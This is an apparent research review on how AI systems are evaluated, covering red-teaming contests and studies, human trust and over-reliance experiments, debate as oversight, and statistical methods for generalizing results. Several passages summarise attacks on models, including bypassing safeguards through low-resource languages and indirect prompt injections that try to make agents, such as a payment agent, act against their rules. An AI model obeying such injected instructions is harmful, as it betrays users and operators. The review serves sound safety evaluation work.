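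Weidinger and colleagues note that most red-teaming is in English, and cite a 2024 finding that people could get past GPT-4's safeguards by using languages with little training data. If testers find no faults in English, that is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe in Korean or Basque, even if the testers are excellent.

### Prizes and experts

Recent competitions pay people to find faults and are open to almost anyone. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies. Participants attacked anonymous AI agents that could use simulated tools, and won money for the number of successes, speed and being first. These rewards attract skilled people, but they may also favour faults that are quick to find over rare ones that take weeks of work.

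A later contest on the same platform tested 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants had 271,588 chats, an average of 585 each, and succeeded 8,648 times. Few crowd workers paid by the hour would keep going that long. The participants were probably more like determined attackers than Ganguli and colleagues' testers were, although people who enter public contests may differ from attackers who avoid attention.

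Experts can find and recognise faults that others can't. Kim and colleagues cite an exercise in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether some of the dangerous instructions their testers obtained would work, because that required knowledge of weapons or chemistry.

But subject experts are not necessarily good stand-ins for a product's users. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed an engineer whose team had brought in psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' standard questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when the questionnaires came from an AI system.

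### Why success rates are not comparable

Red-teaming exercises differ in much more than the choice of testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works on red-teaming. Of these, 38 used human testers and the rest used automated methods.

| Feature | Range in the review |
|---|---|
| Expertise | No stated requirement, crowd workers, security specialists, licensed professionals |
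| Time | 30 minutes to two weeks |
| Incentives | Fixed pay, prize money, or an appeal to help make AI safer |
| Instructions | One line to several hundred words |
| Target | Any harmful behaviour, or one named risk |

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are worth comparing and measure those quantities validly. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

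Published success rates often do not meet the first condition. Kim and colleagues' testers succeeded in 63% of attempts by their own judgement, and Ganguli and colleagues' testers in about 35%. In the contest with 13 models, participants succeeded in 3% of chats. The tasks and the definitions of success were different, so the roughly 20-fold gap between the Korean study and the contest does not measure the relative safety of their models. The contest's rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could experiment before submitting an attack, so the 8,648 successes are 3% of chats but 13% of the 67,634 submissions.

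Repeated tries also affect the success rate. If each try independently has a 3% chance of success, someone who makes ten has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. For the same people and the same model, the reported rate would be 26% if the ten tries were counted as one attempt and 3% if they were counted separately. Ganguli and colleagues showed testers two replies at every turn and asked them to pick the more harmful one, so their testers had more chances than an ordinary user would.

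Feffer and colleagues also tested instructions on AI attackers instead of people. They rewrote five real sets of human instructions into 45 versions and had an AI model use them to make 22,500 attacks on itself and four other models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they did not. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. If the success rate started at 17%, the first change would raise it to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

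If human testers respond similarly, a difference in instructions could easily be mistaken for a difference in safety. That is plausible but untested, and Feffer and colleagues say their simulations can't replace studies of people. The result for examples is also weaker than the result for type of harm, because whether the instructions included examples depended on which of the five originals they came from. Something else about those originals could explain the result.

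Comparisons between models are safest within one exercise, when testers from the same pool are randomly assigned to models and follow the same rules. These comparisons show which model was harder for those testers to attack. The ranking could still change with more skilled testers, for example if one model has many faults that are easy to find and another has a single fault that takes more skill to find.

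### What a clean result rules out

Suppose 300 testers each spend an hour looking for a fault and none finds one. If a share *p* of such people could find one in an hour, the chance that all 300 would fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the usual 95% upper bound on *p* is about 1%. If a million users like the testers each tried for an hour, as many as 10,000 could succeed.

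| Testers, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on share who could succeed | Possible finders among a million similar users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true number could be zero. But to show that at most ten people in a million could find a fault, a developer would need 300,000 testers to try and fail, far more than took part in any exercise described here. Even ten may be too many, because one person who finds a fault can publish it for everyone else to use.

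These figures are valid only if the testers are a random sample of the users. Suppose one user in a thousand is highly skilled and has a 50% chance of finding the fault, and nobody else has any chance. About 500 people in a million would then succeed, but a random sample of 300 users would find nothing 86% of the time. If the developer recruited from a panel with no highly skilled members, the testers would find nothing however many took part, and the 1% bound would not apply to skilled people.

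Time has a similar effect. If an hour's work has a one in a thousand chance of success, 300 testers working for an hour each would have a 74% chance of finding nothing. One person who worked for 100 hours would have about a 10% chance of success if each hour were as productive as the first. In practice, people learn as they go. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants improved markedly after their first success, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short.

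In *APort Vault* (2026), contestants tried to make an AI payment agent send money to someone its rules did not allow. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest of five levels, despite 853 attacks. If the attacks were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.35% per attack. But people usually attack many times, and their attempts tend to be similar, so the attacks are probably not independent. If 85 people had made all 853 attacks, the upper bound on the share of people who could succeed would be about 3.5%.

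The contest is good evidence that the hardest level was not easy to break. It is weaker evidence about what a criminal would achieve, because 98% of the attacks came within one week and a real bank would be worth far more than $5,000 to a thief.

### Pressure on testers

The arithmetic also depends on the testers being free to look for faults and report them. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, and several described pressure to find fewer faults. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win. Another team showed that it could interrupt a weather-prediction system, and angry managers ordered the team to stop.

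Testing often came late, when serious findings would have meant expensive changes or a delayed release. Some teams worked from lists of forbidden words. One outside expert received four or five thousand sensitive terms from a government project and wrote prompts to see whether its chatbot would repeat them. That test could miss dangerous medical advice.

The testers were often junior. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. Few teams used research on actual users, although one company recruited particularly aggressive users to play attackers. That is probably better than having staff imagine what attackers would do, but aggressive users may have little in common with criminals who are patient.

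Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The interviews therefore show that these pressures exist, but not how common they are in China or elsewhere. Someone reading a red-teaming report that found no problems would still want to know whether the testers could choose their own targets and publish what they found.

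### Comparison with real use

Weidinger and colleagues compared three sets of red-teaming conversations with real conversations from 2023 in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. The red-teaming sets were their own, Anthropic's from 2022, and one from a 2023 public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. They grouped up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 topics, and the table gives the shares for five of those topics.

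| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.4% |

Two topics that made up over 40% of users' complaints were almost absent from all three exercises. This is probably partly because the testers set out to provoke harm, while many of these users were asking for ordinary help. STAR's testers also had particular rules to break and couldn't upload documents. The models and writing styles differed as well, which may have affected the grouping. Still, the gap is so large that success rates from these exercises would be a very poor guide to how often ordinary users run into a fault.

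The table provides much less evidence about deliberate misuse, because someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain about it. Malicious requests could make up far more or far less than 0.4% of conversations.

Developers' threat reports, which describe misuse that a company has detected on its own service, are better evidence on that question. The people in them can be very different from paid testers. Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure, for example, concerned trained scientists and state-backed research groups. An hour's work by a crowd worker with no scientific training is poor evidence of what such people might try.

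However, threat reports also have a selection problem. They leave out anyone the company failed to catch and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. The company also chooses which cases to publish. A rise in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection. Like red-teaming, these reports provide strong evidence that something can happen, but they don't reliably show how often it does.

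Published incidents are further evidence that a fault mattered outside a test. Kim and colleagues mention Luda Lee, a Korean chatbot that was suspended after the public criticised its discriminatory remarks. But incidents reach the news only if somebody notices and complains, so they too over-represent visible harms. Few people would have complained publicly about the subtler assumptions of inferiority that Kim and colleagues' participants found.

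A developer could check its red-teaming against its threat reports. If its testers had tried something similar to only five of the 20 kinds of misuse it later detected, its exercises covered at most a quarter of those kinds. Coverage of all misuse could be lower, because neither record would include misuse that both the testers and the company's monitoring missed.

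## Trust experiments: crowd workers and professional users

Most people who use an AI system at work are trying to get a task done, so they may be less likely than red-team testers, who are looking for faults, to notice when its advice is wrong.

### The usual design and its measures

In the usual trust experiment, participants answer a question, see the AI's advice and answer again. The researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can measure:

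- stated trust, or how reliable participants say the AI is
- switching, or how often participants who disagree with the AI adopt its answer
- over-reliance, or how often participants follow the AI when it is wrong.

Participants' first answers, given before they see the AI's advice, matter because some people would be wrong without it. Suppose 100 people get the same wrong advice. Thirty had already chosen that answer, and 28 of the other 70 switch to it. Then 58 people agree with the advice, but it changed the minds of only 28. An experiment that showed the advice from the start and had no unaided group would find 58% agreement, with no way to tell how much of it the AI caused.

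People's stated trust in an adviser can differ from their behaviour because they rate the adviser in general but decide whether to follow it on a particular question. Someone with no idea of the answer may follow an adviser they distrust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% switched to its answer on the next question. They were very unsure of that question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Even so, participants were much less cautious than the rating alone would have suggested.

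### A chatbot that is always wrong

Participants in these experiments answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to a chatbot's answer.

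| Experiment and participants | Feedback after each question | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, students | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3, students | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 4, Prolific members | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

Only the figures from Experiment 3 are over-reliance rates, because it was the only experiment in which the chatbot always argued for a wrong answer on the last question. In the other experiments, the chatbot was right for about half of the participants. Experiment 3 also used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which probably explains its lower figures.

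Students who were told the right answer after each discussion became wary of a bad adviser, while those who weren't told followed a chatbot that was always wrong about as readily as one that was always right. Jones and colleagues assigned this feedback at random in Experiment 3, so a difference between the groups of students is unlikely to explain the result.

However, everyone in the Prolific experiment received feedback, so the most worrying result, that people without feedback don't become more cautious, comes entirely from psychology students at one American university.

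When given feedback, both samples placed more trust in the chatbot with the better record. The gap between the always-right and half-right chatbots was 15 points among students and 35 among Prolific members, but the Prolific experiment also used a newer model and a last question on which people were far more confident. The samples are more comparable at their first disagreement with the half-right chatbot, before it had any record. Both groups were about 90% confident in their own answers at that point, and 77% of the students and 74% of the Prolific members switched. Only about half of the participants disagreed with the chatbot on that question, so the experiments could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.

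Experiment 3 also tested a message that only named an answer. It changed people's minds 17% of the time, compared with 42% for a conversation. Results from older experiments, in which the AI often gave only a label or a number, may therefore understate how readily people follow a chatbot.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and crowd workers. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and a person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems.

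People with AI did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The type of participant made no significant difference.

The task made a large difference to how well people worked with AI. In one set of experiments, the same participant pool worked with equally accurate AI on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a team's result on one task is weak evidence of how it would do on another, even with the same people.

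These averages don't measure over-reliance. In the hotel task, people would have done better by copying the AI every time, so on balance they rejected too much good advice. They may also have accepted some bad advice, but a team's average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

Nearly all of this evidence predates chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, hardly any of which were in the earlier set. The overall pattern was the same. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 SD but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35 SD. Only the 54 experiments that tested the AI alone could contribute to the second figure.

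This time, crowd workers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did. That is a reason to be cautious about using them to predict how much professionals would benefit. But the analysis is exploratory, and crowd workers may have gained less because they had different tasks. The analysis also concerns performance, so it doesn't show whether professionals are better at catching errors.

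### Doctors and lay people

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians a task very similar to one that anonymous internet users had done in an earlier study. Participants saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as highly or less sensitive to a new drug. They chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, and participants could have discovered this from the outcomes.

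In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labeled "highly sensitive". The 105 physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Another 118 physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups.

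The internet users had made the same kinds of mistake, so medical training evidently didn't prevent them. However, Vinas and colleagues tested the two groups at different times, and the earlier version of the task did not describe the labels as coming from an AI. The comparison could therefore have missed it if physicians were somewhat better or worse than lay people.

The participants were also Prolific members who said they were doctors, both in their profiles and in the experiment, but nobody checked their medical licences. They had no reason to think the labels were unreliable. As Vinas and colleagues point out, doctors are trained to follow tested classification systems. A doctor who questioned every system on the evidence of 60 patients would probably do more harm than good.

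Another study seems to show that doctors do resist bad advice. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, with help from an AI that was wrong on 2 of 12 images. When a language model explained the AI's answer, accuracy rose by 13.4 points on images where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. Among 153 primary care physicians, wrong advice made almost no difference.

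But the physicians had a much harder task than the lay people. They had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and got only 11.5% right without help, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more. Xu and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable.

The 320 medical students who were given the physicians' task were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was correct. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that clinical experience protects people from bad advice. Experience may have this effect, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of answering each case correctly would get two cases wrong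 78% of the time, and so could easily look deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would look deferential more often, even if they paid the AI no more attention.

But doctors can clearly over-rely on AI. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure lost 9.1 percentage points of accuracy when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations. It is still uncertain whether doctors over-rely on AI less than crowd workers do, because no study described here gave both groups the same task at the same time, with room for both to perform worse.

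### Mammography in ordinary practice

The best evidence from real work addresses a different question, which is how mammography screening with AI support compares with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison from a Swedish trial. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The AI sorted scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and also helped radiologists spot cancers.

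Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and Epocrates reports that the two methods were equally good at clearing healthy women. The remaining cancers were found between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

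This study is much stronger evidence about actual practice than any experiment with photographs on Prolific, because the radiologists were doing their normal jobs and the patients were women attending routine screening. It makes the comparison a Swedish hospital needs when deciding whether to adopt the system, but a country where one radiologist normally reads each scan would need a different one.

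The trial doesn't measure over-reliance, though, because it compared two whole procedures and did not control when the AI was wrong. Suppose AI led radiologists to find 2 extra cancers per 1,000 women and to dismiss 0.6 that they would otherwise have caught. The net gain would be 1.4, as in the trial, but it would also be 1.4 if they found 1.5 extra and dismissed 0.1. If a faulty update then made the AI miss more cancers, radiologists in the first case would be more likely to miss them too.

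### Stakes, accountability, training and repeated use

The effect of higher stakes on over-reliance is hard to predict. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for correct answers, so their participants had little reason to check the chatbot's reasoning. A nurse who might harm a patient has a strong reason to check, but nurses are also busy, and checking one dose may delay another patient's treatment.

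Accountability can change how much staff rely on an AI, depending on which mistakes their workplace punishes. If they must justify overruling the AI but not following it, they will probably follow it more. If they are responsible for the result either way, they may check the AI's output more carefully. Participants in an online experiment don't face either kind of pressure.

Training could help professionals a lot if it teaches them where a particular system fails. General expertise may help less. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the chatbot on it, although their knowledge was mostly amateur. People who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted somewhat better.

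Workers who use an AI repeatedly get far more experience with it than five conversations or 12 photographs can provide, but they learn from that experience only if they find out when the AI was wrong. A radiologist who misses a cancer may never find out, or may find out only at the woman's next screening, up to two years later in Sweden. For many jobs, the student experiments without feedback may therefore be closer to real working conditions.

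Most trust experiments ask for a first answer before showing the advice, while many workplace tools show their advice immediately. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. The share of physicians who were fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and a language model's explanation first, although each group had only about 19 physicians. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore understate over-reliance on tools that show their advice immediately.

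### How often the AI is wrong

Experimenters need wrong advice to study over-reliance, so they include a lot of it. The AI was wrong on a sixth of the lay participants' images in the dermatology study and on at least half of the early questions in many of Jones and colleagues' groups, error rates that most workplaces would not tolerate for long.

Suppose checking a piece of advice takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, while following wrong advice leads to 20 minutes of repair work. A sensible user would check the advice of an adviser that is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, but not of one that is wrong in 1 of 100.

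| | Wrong in 30 of 100 cases | Wrong in 1 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting an error in the first 20 cases | Over 99% | 18% |
| Average cost of following the advice unchecked | 6 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Average saving from a check | 4.8 minutes | 0.16 minutes |
| Sensible policy | Check everything | Check nothing |
| Share of wrong advice followed | 20% | 100% |
| Wrong advice followed per 100 cases | 6 | 1 |

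The better adviser leads to fewer mistakes, but its over-reliance rate is five times as high, at 100% rather than 20%. A researcher who applied the bad adviser's 20% rate to the better one would predict 0.2 mistakes per 100 cases, when the true number is 1.

If the stakes were higher and a mistake wasted 200 minutes, it would be worth checking even the better adviser's advice, because each check would save 1.6 minutes on average. However, people may not be able to stay attentive when errors are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

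Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to radiologists' normal workload, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. In a laboratory session where half of the scans showed cancer, radiologists missed about 12%. The experiment involved no AI, but it suggests that even studies with real professionals and real cases can make people look more vigilant than they are at work.

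Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation. Participants caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. Online experiments usually give participants one task at a time, which removes one of the conditions that make people inattentive.

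Researchers could test the effect directly by randomly assigning the AI's error rate, but testing low error rates requires many more cases. To observe 200 responses to wrong advice, a researcher needs about 670 cases if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but 20,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

### Non-experts as judges of AI arguments

Some researchers use non-experts as stand-ins for people who will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters argued for different answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the debate. In Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), humans debated similar questions.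 Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for the right or the wrong answer.

The researchers put these judges at a disadvantage by hiding the story from them. A debater could fix that by quoting the right passage, which any careful reader would understand. A future supervisor may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning, as in Irving and Askell's informal debate about theoretical computer science. The results are therefore better evidence about supervisors who lack information than about those who lack ability.

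Jones and colleagues tested reasoning questions with no information hidden from participants, though they used one adviser instead of a debate. Across their four experiments, a chatbot changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. They estimate that the advantage of truth was 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident in their first answer, but only 1 point for those who were 50% confident. A supervisor facing a problem beyond their understanding would presumably resemble the less confident group.

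Debate may work better than a single adviser because an opponent can point out a flaw that the judge missed. Jones and colleagues note that Khan's debates gave the truth a larger advantage, and they suggest trying debates on factual questions like the ones they used. They also report Khan's finding that more skilled arguers weakened the truth's advantage when there was a single adviser.

Real supervisors would probably be trained specialists with more time than a crowd worker and a reason to get the answer right, but they would face more capable AI. Using non-experts with today's AI assumes that these differences roughly cancel out. Researchers could test part of that assumption by showing the same debates to novices, students and specialists. If specialists did much better than novices only on questions the specialists could have answered without the AI, their expertise would help them little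 on the questions for which they need it.

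## Ways to carry a result to another population

Several methods can extend an experiment's result to people who did not take part. Each uses an assumption in place of results from those people, but the assumptions differ a lot in strength and in whether anyone can check them.

### Reweighting

Reweighting applies the weighting formula to individual participants. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the sample, and the researcher then calculates

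estimated effect = weighted average outcome with the treatment − weighted average outcome without it

In the example of a panel with 70% daily chatbot users and a public with 30%, weighting the panel to match the public lowers the estimate from 9.6 points to 6.4. It also makes the estimate less precise, because the 30% of participants who aren't daily users now carry 70% of the weight. With 1,000 panel members, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 570 people picked at random from the public.

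In real studies, researchers have to adjust for many traits at once, and most combinations of age, education and chatbot use contain few participants or none. They therefore estimate how likely a person with given traits was to join the study, and give more weight to participants who were less likely to join. Alternatively, they model how the effect depends on the traits and use that to predict the effect in the target population. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches and, in large samples, give the right answer if either the model of who joins or the model of the effect is right.

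All of these methods work only if researchers have measured every trait that both changes the effect and differs between the sample and the target population, and if the sample includes every group in the target. A missing group is much easier to spot than an unmeasured trait.

Researchers can check a prediction about a target population if someone has also run the experiment there. List describes a 2005 project by Hotz, Imbens and Mortimer, who tried to predict the effect of a job-training programme in one place from its effects in four very different places. They found that adjusting for differences between the places could, in principle, make such predictions work. AI researchers could try the same with Lin and colleagues' election experiments by predicting the Polish result from the American and Canadian ones.

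### When reweighting makes an estimate worse

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a result can carry over and which formula to use. In their main example, someone wants to apply a randomised trial from Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. The natural approach is to take the effect at each age in Los Angeles and weight it by the ages of New Yorkers. Whether this is valid depends on a "selection diagram", in which arrows run from causes to effects and S stands for whatever makes the two cities differ:

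S → age → outcome ← treatment

The arrow from S to age means that the cities have different age distributions. The crucial assumption is that people of the same age would respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities, which the diagram shows by having no arrow from S to the outcome. A researcher has to draw an arrow from S to anything that might work differently in the two cities. If S also pointed to the outcome, weighting by age would not be enough, and if it pointed to everything, researchers could learn nothing about New York from the trial.

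In an uplift trial, S would stand for the differences between attackers and recruits. Weighting the recruits by scientific training would work only if training were the only one of these differences that changes how much AI helps. That is hard to believe, because attackers probably also differ from recruits in motive, time and money.

Pearl and Bareinboim also show that reweighting can introduce an error. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers recorded language skills but not age, and language skills themselves don't affect the outcome. If New Yorkers have the same ages but learn languages younger, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged, and weighting by language skills would make it wrong. If New Yorkers' skills differ because their ages do, the result needs some adjustment. The data on skills and outcomes can look the same in both cases, so researchers can't choose the right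 formula without knowing why the populations differ.

The same thing could easily happen with chatbot use. Suppose a persuasive chatbot moves people who trust AI by 12 points and everyone else by 4, and that how often people use chatbots has no effect of its own. On the panel, 80% of daily users trust AI and 20% of the others do, so the average effect is 10.4 points among daily users, 5.6 among the others, and 9.0 across the panel. Reweighting to a public with 30% daily users gives 7.0. If the public uses chatbots less than the panel but trusts AI as much, the true effect on the public is still 9.0, and the unweighted estimate is more accurate. But if 80% of daily users and 20% of others in the public trust AI, as on the panel, 7.0 is correct. A survey of the public that measured both trust and use would show which case applies.

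Assigning a trait at random is a more reliable way to learn whether it changes an effect, and EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* recommends doing so where feasible. Researchers can't assign age or ideology, but they could give a random half of their participants a month's practice with a chatbot before the experiment. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, though, testing whether an effect differs between groups requires about four times the sample needed to test the effect itself. That figure applies when the difference is as large as the effect, and a difference half as large requires about 16 times the sample.

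### Carrying over only the direction of an effect

A researcher who can't defend an estimate of an effect's size in another population may still be able to defend a claim about its direction. To do this, the researcher deliberately varies the people, tasks, outcomes or places, and assumes that the effect in the target population lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. Under that assumption, if every effect in the study is positive, the effect in the target population is positive too.

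If a test requires clear evidence in every group, one noisy result can prevent any conclusion. A looser test asks whether the effect is positive in at least *r* of *K* groups. The researcher calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the treatment did not help. They then order the p-values from smallest to largest and multiply the *r*-th by *K* − *r* + 1, or use the product for a smaller *r* if that is larger. Suppose a persuasion study in five countries gives p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20. The result for at least four countries is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the result for all five is 0.20. The study therefore supports a positive effect in at least four of the five countries, but it gives little reason to expect one in a target population that resembles the country with the p-value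 of 0.20.

Assuming that attackers' uplift lies between that of novices and that of specialists can give the right direction but the wrong size. In the earlier illustration of an 18-step task, people of intermediate skill gained 25 points, while those at the two extremes gained 0.6 and 8. Knowing only the direction seldom settles whether to release a model, because the dispute is usually about how much the model helps. It is more useful for questions such as whether debate makes judges more or less accurate.

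### Bounds for people who are missing

Bounds require no claim that the missing people resemble the participants. Suppose the estimate of 6.4 points holds for 80% of the public, and the other 20% never join panels. If the effect on them could be anywhere from −10 to 30 points, the effect on the whole public lies between

0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 3.1 and 0.8 × 6.4 + 0.2 × 30 = 11.1

The width of this range is the share of people who are missing multiplied by the width of the range assumed for them (0.2 × 40 = 8 points), so the range widens in proportion to the share missing.

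| Share of the target missing | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 11.1 |
| 50% | −1.8 | 18.2 |
| 100% | −10 | 30 |

Under these assumptions, the effect must be positive as long as less than 39% of the public is missing. In the last row, which describes attackers in an uplift trial, the bounds come entirely from the assumption and the experiment contributes nothing.

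The range of −10 to 30 is a judgement that needs justification. On a scale from 0 to 100, the only limits that need none are −100 and 100, which would put the figure for the whole public between −14.9 and 25.1. The bounds also have to allow for sampling error. If the figure of 6.4 has a margin of error of 1 point, the bounds based on the −10 to 30 range widen to 2.3 and 11.9.

A small study of people missing from a panel can help more than enlarging the panel. For example, if a researcher reaches 100 of them by telephone and their answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 8 points. If the estimated effect is 2 points, the range for the missing group is −6 to 10, and the range for the whole public narrows to between 3.9 and 7.1.

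Regulators can also run the calculation in reverse. If they would act only on an effect of at least 10 points, the effect on the missing fifth would have to be more than 24 points, nearly four times the effect on everyone else. They may be able to judge whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact range.

### Varying people, places and tasks

Researchers can also design a study so that generalizing from it requires fewer assumptions. One way is to include the variation that matters. For example, an uplift trial could test both novices and trained biologists on two different tasks.

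The political scientists Slough and Tyson warn against getting this variation by comparing studies that different teams have already run. They show mathematically that replicating a study does not, in general, teach researchers about its external validity, and can mislead them unless they pay close attention to how each study was designed. The weapons-planning trials of 2026, for example, differed in the participants' skill, the time limit, the comparison group and the scoring. If two of them found similar uplift, the effect might be the same for novices and experts, or a difference in the tasks might have offset a real effect of skill. Researchers would learn much more about skill from one trial that put novices and experts through the same protocol than from two separate trials.

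Field experiments change the setting of a study. The eight-week persuasion experiment, for example, replaced an assigned conversation with everyday chatbot use, so its researchers did not have to guess how often a suitable topic would come up. They still had to assume that people who agreed to join resembled people who did not.

### Worst-case tests and upper bounds

When researchers test for dangerous capabilities, they often choose conditions that should make an AI system look as helpful as possible. They remove the model's safeguards, train participants to use the model, and pay bonuses for success. If even these participants gain nothing, attackers working under ordinary conditions should gain nothing either. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies in biology and chemistry. Most thought participants in such worst-case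 tests should be trained in AI or already familiar with it.

When researchers cannot recruit attackers, they can sensibly rely on the assumption that recruits gain at least as much as attackers would. This is a weaker assumption than that recruits resemble attackers, but it can still be false.

Carrying a result to another population is most secure for conditions that affect only the group with AI. Removing safeguards is the best example, since it does nothing for people who have only the internet. Extra time, money or scientific skill helps both groups and may shrink the gap between them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups in AI, because training only the AI group may also teach it some biology or chemistry and inflate the result.

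A test can give participants more than a real attacker would have in one respect and less in another. For example, participants who have an unrestricted model for five hours may gain less than an attacker who has a restricted model for five months. Researchers also replace dangerous pathogens with harmless ones, which may be easier or harder to make than the pathogens they stand in for.

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on the others. Suppose there are ten routes, and AI has an independent 10% chance of helping a lot on each. After a trial finds nothing on the first, there is still a 61% chance that AI helps a lot on at least one of the other nine, and attackers would have reason to look for that route.

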